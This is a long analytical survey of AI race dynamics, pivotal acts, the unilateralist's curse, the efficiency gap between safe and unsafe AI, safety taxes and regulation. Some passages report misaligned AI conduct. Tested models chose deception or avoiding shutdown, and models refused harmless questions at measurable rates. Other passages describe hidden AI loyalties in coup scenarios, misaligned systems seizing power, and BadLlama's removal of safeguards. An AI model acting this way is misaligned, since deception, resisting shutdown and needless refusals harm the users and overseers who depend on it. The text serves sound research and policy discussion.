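In the simplest case, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The reduction also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if that team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The expected gain and loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, safety is ½ and the chance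 of disaster is 50%.

The table uses their formulas with *µ* = 1, meaning the most skilled possible team leads the least skilled by exactly as much as a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
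| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Greater enmity always increases the risk. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than precautions. If *µ* is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

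Knowledge of their own or their rivals' capabilities increases the danger because teams can use it to decide when to gamble. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate, and so does a leader who sees a rival close behind. Risk is lowest in every row of the table when teams lack this knowledge. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also prevent teams from building the trust they need to reach an agreement that could take them out of the equilibrium altogether.

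A known plan for a pivotal act would raise enmity, *e*. A company that expects the winner to destroy its computers has much less reason to be pleased if the winner's AI is safe. In the table, the risk for two teams that know nothing about their skill goes from zero to 50% when enmity rises from 0.5 to 1. The effect is smaller in most other cases, and a company that already regards its rival's victory as a disaster would not change its behaviour.

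The model assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome and that teams can't make binding promises, so it describes the worst kind of race. People also may not behave as it predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. The unsafe choice gave faster progress and a higher immediate payoff, but added to a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Attitudes to risk did not fully explain who chose the unsafe option. Participants' own early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered.

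That supports the fifth step of Critch's argument, in which fear of losing makes rivals reckless. But the risk in the experiment was private, while a disaster with AGI could kill the other team and everybody else. Lab staff who believe this might be more careful than people playing for a payoff, or they might decide that only they can be trusted to win.

### The unilateralist's curse

Wentworth assumes that his virus would work as advertised. In practice, somebody would have to judge beforehand whether it would, and the more people who are able to release it, the more likely it is that one of them judges wrongly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

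Suppose ten projects could each carry out a pivotal act that would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for humanity, but each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the act beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. In general, if *N* actors each have an independent chance *p* of making the mistake, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. To keep the group's risk at 5%, each of the ten projects could have only about a 0.5% chance of error.

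If the ten projects all relied on the same analysis, the chance would be closer to 5%. The chance also depends on the size of the harm. Bostrom and colleagues model each actor's estimate as the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. When the true value is −1, a single actor goes ahead about 16% of the time, and at least one of four does so about half the time. When the true value is −3, at least one of ten does so only about 1% of the time. The curse therefore applies mainly to acts whose harm is small compared with people's uncertainty about it. A pivotal act could do enormous harm, but the uncertainty about that harm is also enormous because nobody has tried anything similar.

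One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859 and reportedly thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Being more optimistic than his neighbours about the effects of introducing rabbits was enough to make Austin the one who did it, even if he was no greedier or more careless than they were on average.

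*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* applies the idea to AGI, since the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes will be able to disable their rivals, but a defender of pivotal acts who expects AGI to spread quickly must also expect the number of possible unilateralists to grow quickly.

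Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in such a situation should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their evidence and discuss it, though a laboratory planning a surprise attack can hardly discuss it with the targets. They could also correct for the curse privately. Each actor would assume that its own estimate is the most optimistic in the group, work out the probable true value on that assumption, and act only if that value is positive. In one version of the model, where the values of initiatives and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1, two actors should each proceed only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1.

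*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, addresses this last possibility. It argues that people mistakenly treat the curse as a flaw in any group of independent actors, when actors who know they are fallible will already act conservatively. This is true, and it gives a laboratory a usable rule. If several others could have performed the same act and chose not to, their restraint is evidence against it. But to apply the rule, a laboratory has to guess how many others have faced the choice, and those others may have kept it secret.

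*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that people who act without society's consent have often done good, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. The essay may well be right about most inventions and dissidents, and when one of them was wrong, other people could usually limit the damage. History is less useful for judging an act that nobody could reverse, because if such an act had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

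The curse also works against Critch's preferred alternative. If an initiative needs everyone's agreement, any one party can block it. Bostrom and colleagues show that this is mathematically the same problem with the sign reversed. They give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Suppose ten governments must all sign a treaty that would prevent dangerous AGI, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that the treaty is harmful. The chance that at least one refuses is again about 40%. An arrangement that needs a large majority instead of unanimity would suffer less from both problems.

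### What would the winners do next?

A pivotal act could succeed and still end badly, because the people who carried it out would have more power than anyone in history. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. In the past, a coup needed the obedience of many soldiers, officials and technicians, and some of them could refuse. A group whose AI can do those jobs would not need those people. The leader of a project could have the AI trained to obey only him, hide that loyalty in systems that seem to serve the public, or keep the most capable version for himself.

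A project that plans a pivotal act would have to create many of these conditions on purpose. It would need an AI that would attack other people's property on command, secrecy about what the AI can do, and access limited to a few people. A safeguard that made the AI refuse to help with a coup might also make it refuse to disable a foreign data centre. The recruitment Critch describes would have filled the laboratory with people who had already agreed to use force without permission.

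One commenter on the report argued that anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the seizure of power, and could not easily use other people to control it, since they might try to stop the coup. The same applies to a well-meaning laboratory that performs a pivotal act in secret, because the secrecy would exclude outsiders who might have noticed a hidden fault in its AI.

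Soares regards this danger as a problem to plan for. He agrees that it would be wrong for a few people to decide how the future goes, and asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morality forever two thousand years ago. He proposes that the group end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some process that allows moral views to develop. The group should not rush that second stage, because there is plenty of time once nobody can destroy the world with AGI.

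He is fairly confident that a group able to do this would also want to, because he thinks the high level of competence and sanity needed to solve alignment tends to go together with a willingness to give up control. As far as he knows, all the serious alignment researchers are trying to avoid leaving their own mark on the future. But the researchers might not get to decide. A company's owners or its government could take the AI from them without having shown any competence in alignment. The researchers' present views are also weak evidence of what they would do, because none of them has yet held the kind of power they say they would give away.

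### Racing and the time society needs

A project that wants to overpower its rivals usually has to be ahead of them, so planning a pivotal act gives it a reason to race. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is against a country's own interests, even if the country is likely to win. They define racing as making decisions about AI mainly to get AGI sooner than others.

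Supporters of racing often say that slowing down would not make AI safer, because researchers need advanced systems to study and will soon need them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this argument overlooks social responses that take time, such as passing laws after a public debate. A better AI does not by itself produce a treaty that stops the loser of a race from starting a preventive war. Racing also encourages developers to keep their ideas secret so that nobody copies them, which prevents the public from debating or supervising those ideas.

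They think racing would damage technical work too. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Many safety methods also depend on somebody being able to stop. An audit that finds hidden goals in a new model is of little use to a company that feels it must release the model.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare their position with that of supporters of racing by assigning each outcome a number for its value to one country. They stress that only the order of the numbers matters.

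| Outcome for one country | Value according to supporters of racing | Value according to *Against racing to AGI* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 5 |
| It races and its rival does not | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the supporters' values, a country does better by racing than by holding back, whatever its rival does. With the other values, it does better by making the same choice as its rival. Game theorists call this second case a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. If we take the numbers literally for illustration, holding back is the better choice in this case when the chance that the rival races is below two-thirds.

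The strongest objection to the paper is that the rival may race anyway. Most of the danger would then exist regardless of what the more careful country did. Joining the race would add only a little to the risk of catastrophe and would greatly reduce the chance that the rival ends up dominating the careful country. A defender of pivotal acts can similarly argue that if a reckless company is going to build AGI next year, a careful one gains nothing by being second.

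Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the premise that a country can be certain its rival will race no matter what, so they do not say what it should do in that case. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race too, so fear of a race can help cause one. In the illustration, if racing would make the rival certain to race, holding back is better as long as the chance of the rival racing anyway is below 80%. They also argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download. That evidence could go out of date quickly, and the paper mentions an official American AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.

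Even certainty about the rival would not show that a country should race, because human extinction may be much worse than domination by another country. Suppose joining the race raises the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points and lowers the chance of domination by 40. Racing is then worthwhile only if extinction is less than eight times as bad as domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this comparison of harms but leave it out of the values they assign, and they are unsure what a country should do in that case.

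## How large a cost of safety can society absorb?

A project that neither stops nor overpowers its rivals can still offer everyone a safe AI. Whether people choose it will depend largely on the *efficiency gap*, which is how much cheaper or more capable unsafe AI is for the same work. Professional norms and light regulation may be enough to close a small gap, but if the gap is large, governments will have to keep people from using unsafe AI even though it would make them much richer than their neighbours.

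### Christiano's model

Paul Christiano's essay on Arbital offers a simple model. He calls a system *efficient* if it is as cheap and effective, for the tasks people give it, as anything else they could build with the available technology. A system can include people, so if a safe AI needs a human supervisor, its cost includes the supervisor's wages. A system that costs twice as much as the cheapest one for the same task is 50% efficient.

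He calls a system *safe* if it applies its efforts in the way its users would want. In particular, the users must keep control of most of the money and influence it acquires. He measures safety by the fraction of the output that the user can expect to capture. If a trading AI earns $100 million and diverts $20 million to buying computers for its own purposes, its safety is 80%. Many futurists expect real systems to be either almost perfectly safe or not safe at all. The model covers this case by averaging over the possible outcomes, so an AI with an 80% chance of obeying completely and a 20% chance of taking everything also has a safety of 80%.

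If no AI is both efficient and safe, some people will give up safety for efficiency. Most will do so for higher returns. Others may share the goals of an unsafe system, value the spread of intelligence for its own sake, or trade with someone who subsidises unsafe AI for either of those reasons. They can all reinvest what they earn, so resources managed by unsafe AI grow faster than those managed by safe AI, and the original human population gradually loses influence.

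For example, suppose the resources that people invest safely grow continuously at 5% a year, and unsafe resources start at 1% of the total. If unsafe resources grow *k* times as fast, the ratio of unsafe to safe resources after *t* years is (1/99) × *e*^(0.05(*k* − 1)*t*).

| Growth of unsafe resources | Share after 10 years | Share after 50 years | Time until they are half of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
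| 1.1 times as fast | 1.05% | 1.3% | About 920 years |
| 2 times as fast | 1.6% | 11% | About 92 years |
| 10 times as fast | 48% | Practically everything | About 10 years |

In the last case, the ratio of unsafe to safe resources grows about 90-fold in ten years. Christiano estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply proportional influence by 30 to 1,000 per decade. He gets the lower figure by comparing the advantage with average economic growth, and the higher one by comparing it with the returns on other investments. In the formula above, these figures correspond to safe growth of about 3.8% and 7.7% a year, so the example falls between them. If the unsafe share starts at 1%, a 30-fold increase in the ratio brings that share to 23%, and a 1,000-fold increase brings it to 91%.

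A ban that almost everyone obeyed would not help for long against a tenfold gap. If unsafe resources started at 0.01% of the total instead of 1%, they would reach half the total after about 20 years instead of 10.

### Why aim for 90%?

Christiano thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap between safe and unsafe AI, but probably can't handle a tenfold one. Small gaps may close almost by themselves. He expects researchers and engineers to be happier working for projects they believe benefit humanity, so an unsafe project would have to pay more or accept worse staff. A government could close the rest of the gap with, for example, an insurance requirement that added 10% to the cost of running unsafe AI. A treaty might not be needed, because he thinks action by the most efficient jurisdictions would be enough.

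To offset a tenfold gap in the same way, the government would have to make unsafe AI ten times as expensive. Anyone who evaded the rule could then outgrow everyone who obeyed it, and any country that refused to adopt it would attract the industry. Christiano would be surprised if international coordination were strong enough for this, and compares the task to nuclear disarmament.

He therefore thinks raising the efficiency of safe AI from 10% to 90% is more valuable than raising it from 1% to 10%. Suppose society's chance of coping is 2% when safe AI is 1% efficient, 10% when it is 10% efficient, 75% at 90% efficiency and 85% at full efficiency. The step from 1% to 10% then adds 8 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, the step from 10% to 90% adds 65, and the last step adds 10. The first step adds little because the remaining efficiency gap is still too large for society to handle,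 and the last adds little because society could probably have managed the gap anyway.

These chances are guesses about politics and can't be calculated from the growth model. The model shows how quickly the pressure builds, but a country might tolerate a 10% disadvantage for decades or abandon safety at the first recession.

### Where the model may mislead

Christiano assumes that output rises in proportion to efficiency. But in a war, or in a market where every customer buys the best product, a safe AI that is 10% worse may win nothing. Its owner would then have a much stronger reason to switch to an unsafe one than a 10% loss of output would give. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants in earlier contest experiments often took greater risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all. Large efficiency gaps may matter less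 than they do in Christiano's model, though, because an unsafe business growing at 50% a year would soon run short of chips, electricity and customers.

Growth may not be steady either. If AI made the safe economy grow at 50% a year, a 10% advantage in growth rate would bring unsafe resources from 1% to half of the total in about 92 years instead of 920, and a tenfold advantage would take about a year. If one project could prevail within weeks, slow compounding would hardly matter.

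The cost gap between safe and unsafe AI could also widen. Suppose an AI does a job for $100 and a person checks the work for another $10, so the safe arrangement costs 10% more than the unsafe one. If the AI's cost falls to $1 while the checking still costs $10, the safe arrangement costs 11 times as much as the unsafe one. Christiano expects this, and concludes that in the long run an efficient system must need almost no human labour. A safety method that is affordable today could therefore fail his test later, unless machines take over the checking and people have good reason to trust them.

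The model's most serious problem is that it leaves out sudden catastrophes. In the model, unsafe AI takes a growing share of the world's resources but never kills everyone. Suppose that unsafe AI with a 1% share has a 2% chance each year of causing a global disaster. The chance over ten years is about 18%, and it would be almost the same whether unsafe resources grew 1.1 times as fast as safe ones or at the same rate. Because the model uses averages, it also assigns the same safety of 90% to two very different situations. In one, every AI diverts 10% of its output and people lose a tenth of their wealth. In the other, there is a 10% chance that all AIs take everything at once, which may kill people.

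Christiano says that many unsafe systems may not fit the model, and he warns against relying on conclusions that are very sensitive to it. A smaller gap still helps in a world with sudden catastrophes, because fewer people will have a reason to choose the dangerous system. But his view that society can handle a 10% gap depends on a few cheaters doing limited damage. If a single cheater could destroy the world, society would have to stop every one, and even a 1% gap might tempt somebody.

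### What does safety cost in practice?

Researchers usually measure the cost of safety as lost performance, which they call an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". The tax is how much a model's test score drops after safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) applies this definition to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. If the model reasons at least as well after the training as before, the tax is zero.

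Making a model safer can make it much less capable. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on examples of reasoning about safety lowered its average accuracy on reasoning tests by about 7%. Training it on simple refusals of harmful requests lowered its accuracy by about 31%, but made it safer than the other examples did. After the same refusal training, two other 32-billion-parameter models each lost about 15 points on a test of difficult science questions.

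Safety training can also make a model refuse questions it should answer. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that, across 16 countries, models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of questions about sensitive cultural matters and 12.4% of harmless ones, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. Among 17 models of known size, the gap did not reliably grow or shrink with size. In two families of models, however, it grew with each further stage of training. Developers therefore can't count on larger models to close the gap, but they may be able to narrow it by changing their methods.

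*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) counts only usefulness lost on harmless requests, since not every refusal is a loss. It also compares each model with a version that has had no safety training. Otherwise, an experimenter could mistake a model's poor Swahili for an effect of safety training.

A cheaper method is to change the data a model is first trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of text). For one model, they added documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved well, which made up about 1% of the total. They then tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the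 extra documents. On scenarios that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

The extra text added about 1% to the amount of training, not counting the work of writing the documents with other AIs. Average scores across seven common tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues also found that developers could get most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of the training, so a company could apply the method to a model it had nearly finished. After the same further training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the documents.

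These results are encouraging for such a small expense, but the models were far weaker than the leading ones and were choosing between written answers. A model that picks "accept shutdown" in a test might behave differently if it had real tasks to finish and the means to resist.

Other researchers try to reduce the safety tax during safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a method that leaves the parameters most important for reasoning unchanged, and reports a finding that shorter written reasoning in the safety examples gives a better trade-off between safety and reasoning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) restricts safety training to changes that should, to a first approximation, preserve general ability. Training a model to reason better can also make it less safe, so a developer may have to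 incur the safety tax again after each improvement.

Human review may put a developer at a much greater disadvantage than any of this. The AI researcher David Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, points out that an organisation now takes weeks to discuss results and decide what to do next, whereas an AI that acted on its own results could continue within milliseconds. He gave no measurements, but if an AI finishes an experiment in an hour and its owners take a week to discuss each result, they work at less than 1% of the speed of a rival that skips the discussion. If they discuss only every hundredth result, they work at about 37% of the rival's speed, but a problem could go unnoticed for 99 experiments.

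To turn any of the test scores into an efficiency in Christiano's sense, we would have to know how much more a developer must spend to make up the lost performance. If a model that cost 25% more to run could make up the loss, the safe AI would be 80% efficient. If no amount of money could make it up for some task, such as finding flaws in military software, the safe AI's efficiency at that task would be zero. The loss of 4 points is probably closer to Christiano's 10% gap than to his tenfold one, but waiting for people could easily reduce efficiency tenfold or more.

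### Who would pay?

Whether a company will accept a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety depends on its situation as well as on the size of the loss. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a reasonable but rushed developer who weighs safety against usefulness. If extra usefulness brings diminishing returns, a developer with a more capable AI can give up more of it. But when adoption becomes a political question, the loss of usefulness is only one predictor of the outcome and may not be the most important. Governments can reject a measure that sacrifices little usefulness because it embarrasses a minister, or adopt one that sacrifices a lot because voters are frightened.

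Competition reduces the resources companies will devote to safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms in the model, they devote more of it to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they continue to race even though each would expect a net loss from reaching AGI.

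Governments might help by making computing cheaper, but developers could spend the savings on performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that the effect on safety depends on whether performance or safety improves faster with more computing. Subsidizing a company often helps if it cares much more about safety than its competitors do, but can do harm if it cares only a little more, partly because the subsidy intensifies the competition.

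### Does a small improvement make AI more dangerous?

Krueger dislikes the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a fixed sacrifice is enough to get an aligned system. A developer who accepts a 4-point loss gets better behaviour in some tests, but still may not know what the AI will do outside them. Some people speak of a negative tax, since alignment can make an AI more useful. Krueger replies that this ignores the cost of assurance, meaning the work of finding out whether a system is safe. Christiano's definition can include this work, because the time and wages of everyone who checks a system are part of its cost. The objection is much more serious for the published measurements, because nearly all of them leave that work out.

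Krueger also describes a "ditch of danger", in which the risk is greatest at intermediate levels of alignment. Nobody wants to release an AI so badly aligned that it is useless. As alignment improves, the AI becomes useful while still being untrustworthy, and companies have a strong incentive to release it. Suppose that an AI with a 50% chance of causing a disaster is too unreliable to sell, so nobody releases one. Better training cuts the chance to 5%, and 20 companies each release a system. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster rises from zero to 64%. With more progress, the chance per system falls to 0.1%, and even if 100 companies each release one, the probability of at least one disaster is below 10%.

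Companies may knowingly enter the ditch because most of the harm would fall on other people. Krueger imagines someone who can make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. That person's own risk of death is tiny, but with about eight billion people in the world, the expected number of deaths is about 8,000. If a million such systems were released, and they failed independently, the chance of extinction would be about 63%.

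Even if partial progress on alignment raises risk, further progress eventually lowers it again, so the argument shows only that stopping partway is dangerous. A law against releasing AI until independent experts had judged it trustworthy would let researchers get through the dangerous stage without exposing everyone else, if governments could enforce it. The situation before any progress on alignment is also less safe than the argument assumes. A badly aligned AI that behaves well during testing may look useful from the beginning, and then companies will release it whether or not anybody improves alignment.

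### Risk compensation

Robert Trager and colleagues treat this problem more formally in their safety-performance trade-off model. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* introduces the model with a hypothetical case. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems at little cost and tell every company and government, but the systems that companies release a few years later are just as risky as before. This happens because of *risk compensation*, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Cyclists may ride faster in helmets, though usually not fast enough to cancel the whole benefit. Competition gives AI companies a further reason to go faster.

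In a simplified example, a company can release a cautious AI with a 40% chance of winning the market or a bold one with a 60% chance. It cares only about winning without a disaster, so it multiplies each version's chance of winning by its chance of avoiding disaster and chooses the one with the higher result.

| State of safety research | Cautious version: disaster risk and result | Bold version: disaster risk and result | Risk the company takes |
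|---|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 2%; 39.2% | 40%; 36% | 2% |
| All risks halved | 1%; 39.6% | 20%; 48% | 20% |
| All risks divided by 50 | 0.04%; 40% | 0.8%; 59.5% | 0.8% |

The modest breakthrough makes both versions safer, but it also makes the bold version worthwhile, so the company takes ten times as much risk. After the large breakthrough, even the bold version is safer than the cautious one used to be.

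The increase is so large because the company has only two versions to choose from. If it could choose from many versions in between, it would usually take a little more risk and lose part of the safety benefit, or at worst all of it. Modeling Cooperation says that a net increase in risk is possible in Trager's model but "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Such an increase requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins.

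Risk compensation also has a limit. A company that is already releasing the most capable AI it can build has no bolder version to switch to, so every safety improvement reduces its risk. In the example, if the bold version had a 30% risk from the start, the company would already have chosen it, and halving the risk would bring it down to 15%. Safety research may therefore do the most good at the most reckless companies, provided they adopt it. Companies that already hold back for safety are more likely to use a small safety improvement to increase performance. The research might also help companies invent more capable systems, which would weaken the limit.

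States might respond the same way. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rivals who can deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if one is far behind, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A small safety improvement could tempt such a state to deploy the technology before catching up.

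It may matter which kind of safety research succeeds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. If they get ahead of that knowledge, they risk a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. They are more willing to keep to a safe pace when safety knowledge advances faster, and also when getting ahead of it is more dangerous. A method that only made reckless development less dangerous could therefore weaken their reason for restraint. Even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as AI can, both firms may race if each expects the other to.

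### Is any safety research harmless by itself?

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argues that no field of technical research is sure to help humanity regardless of how people use it. Someone building an unsafe AGI can have an obedient AI write code and a truthful one answer questions. Interpretability tools help developers understand their systems and so build the next ones faster. Critch adds that alignment advances almost always bring AGI closer, because companies immediately use them to improve products and build tools for their engineers.

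He does not claim that bringing AGI closer is always bad. If the world kept accumulating chips for years without using them for AGI, a later breakthrough could lead to very sudden progress, so an earlier and more gradual start might be safer. He advises researchers to work out who will receive their ideas and what those people will probably do with them.

One reader agreed that an obedient AI could still destroy the world but denied that this made obedience research a gamble. If people are much more likely to die because nobody can make an AI obey than because an AI obeys the wrong people, the research does good on average, even if it speeds up AI development. For example, a discovery that lowered the chance of the first catastrophe from 30% to 20% and raised the chance of the second from 10% to 15% would be worth having.

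That is a good answer to anyone who would give up alignment research because people might misuse it. But the 15% is a prediction about who will control AI and how they will behave, so the reader has used a social model too. A researcher who expects a dictator to adopt the discovery first might put the figure at 40% and keep the work private.

Another reader of *Safety isn't safety without a social model* thought some technical work was overwhelmingly positive because it improved the culture around safety. His main example was BadLlama, a demonstration in which researchers removed the safeguards from one of Meta's openly available models. Such work shows people outside the field that a danger is real, which may make them more willing to make sacrifices for safety, even though the work doesn't directly make any AI safer.

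### A climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, go further and argue that safety measures might be worse than none. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb high enough for the fall to kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

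1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The paper concludes that we should not make AI safer. It does not apply this reasoning to most safety measures, because locking a door, for example, doesn't help burglars become more powerful. It also calls its conclusion counterintuitive and invites readers to find the false premise.

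An optimist will reject the first premise and say that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues have three answers. First, every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. Second, near-perfect safety is extremely hard because preventing every disaster takes far more precision than causing one. Third, if people use AI for protection, its power to protect and its power to harm will both fluctuate, so sooner or later its power to harm will be greater.

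A second reply is to soften the climber's fall, which they concede sometimes works. Handles fixed to the rock would help her get higher but would also give her something to grab as she fell, so installing them might be worthwhile. But they doubt anyone could contain the damage from a very powerful AI, and some of it, such as deaths, would be permanent.

A third reply is that we should count every disaster, not just the first. They give the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we should, even though this makes the first successful attack much larger. They agree about the terrorist but say that AI is different because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen regardless, since a small early disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one.

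This reply is the most useful of the three because it shows what the argument depends on. Suppose AI without safety measures soon causes a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and continued development would later cause one that kills 10 million. Let *q* be the chance that the first disaster frightens people into stopping development. Without safety measures, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 + (1 − *q*) × 10 million. Suppose instead that safety measures prevent the early disaster and have a chance *s* of preventing the later one. The expected number of deaths is then (1 − *s*) × 10 million, which is lower if *s* is greater than *q* − 0.001.

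So withholding safety is better only if a small disaster is more likely to stop people than safety measures are to prevent the large one. Cappelen and colleagues reach their conclusion by assuming that failure is certain, which sets *s* to zero, and by considering only the first failure, which in effect sets *q* to one. Their three answers to the optimist are reasons to think *s* is small if AI keeps getting more powerful forever. Those reasons are weaker if people stop at a level of power they can manage, and a longer period without disasters may give people time to agree on that level.

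Nobody has a good estimate of *q*. After 10,000 deaths, governments might ban advanced AI, or they might blame one careless company and let the others continue. People who want to warn the world also have better means than leaving AI unsafe, such as demonstrations like BadLlama, which can alarm a government without killing anybody.

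## Could social measures work without a technical solution?

If governments could keep everyone from building AGI, nobody would need to know how to make it safe. Otto Barten, who works on reducing existential risk, argues that people who fear extinction should therefore put regulation ahead of alignment research. Others have drafted rules for a worldwide ban. Such a ban would have to stop every developer in every country for as long as AGI remained dangerous.

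### Barten's case for regulation

Barten is mainly concerned with AI takeover, and he sees three ways to protect the world from unsafe AI for good, whoever builds it:

1. An aligned AI performs a pivotal act that keeps anyone from ever building an unaligned one.
2. Regulation denies people access to advanced AI for as long as necessary.
3. Defence proves easier than attack, so aligned superintelligences can protect people from unaligned ones indefinitely.

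As far as Barten can tell, the leading laboratories are not aiming for a pivotal act, and he expects attack to be easier than defence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives one reason why defence may be harder. Even if people could eventually secure every important computer system, attackers might have capable AI before that work was finished.

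The remaining route is regulation. Governments would need it even if alignment were solved, because careless or malicious people could still run a superintelligence without safeguards. But rules strong enough to stop all of those people could also stop the leading laboratories. If governments could enforce such rules indefinitely, they would remove the risk of takeover without anyone solving alignment. Barten admits that his list may be incomplete and that all three routes look difficult, but he thinks regulation is the best option.

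Stopping everyone from building AGI is harder than stopping everyone except a few favoured companies. If the United States licensed three American companies to build it and banned all others, it would keep the wealth and military power it expects from those three. A total ban would mean giving up those benefits, so it requires much more political will, even if inspectors use the same tools. A total ban is easier in other respects, because nobody has to judge which companies are safe and China is more likely to accept a rule that also applies to Americans.

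One commenter objected that even a single aligned AGI could make the world a lot safer by helping to detect and stop dangerous ones. Barten replied that it could stop existing AGIs from doing harm, but only if defence was strong enough. He said it could also keep people from building dangerous ones, probably against their will. Only a state could do that legally, so he counted it as regulation with an AI's help. He thought such help might reduce the risk somewhat, but that getting the regulation at all was more urgent.

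His reply shows that an aligned AGI would not replace regulation, but he concedes that alignment could make regulation work better. Suppose somebody starts a secret AGI project every year, and inspectors have a 95% chance of catching each one in time. They would have about a 36% chance of catching every project for 20 years. If an aligned AI raised their success rate to 99% per project, that chance would rise to about 82%.

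Roko's *Architects of our own demise* (2023) prompted a similar argument. The essay called for people to stop developing AI and destroy the factories that make its chips. Roko, who later wrote that he had significantly changed his mind, thought people had to both solve alignment and find a stable arrangement in which humans remained the main beneficiaries of civilisation. A commenter called Max H thought either a technical solution or competent global governance would mostly suffice. He argued that governments able to prevent AGI indefinitely could probably solve many other problems too, so people would prosper without AGI. If researchers could make an AI do exactly what they intended, he mostly trusted them to choose something good for everyone. Another commenter called this quite a gamble, because the lead researcher would have to turn down nearly infinite power.

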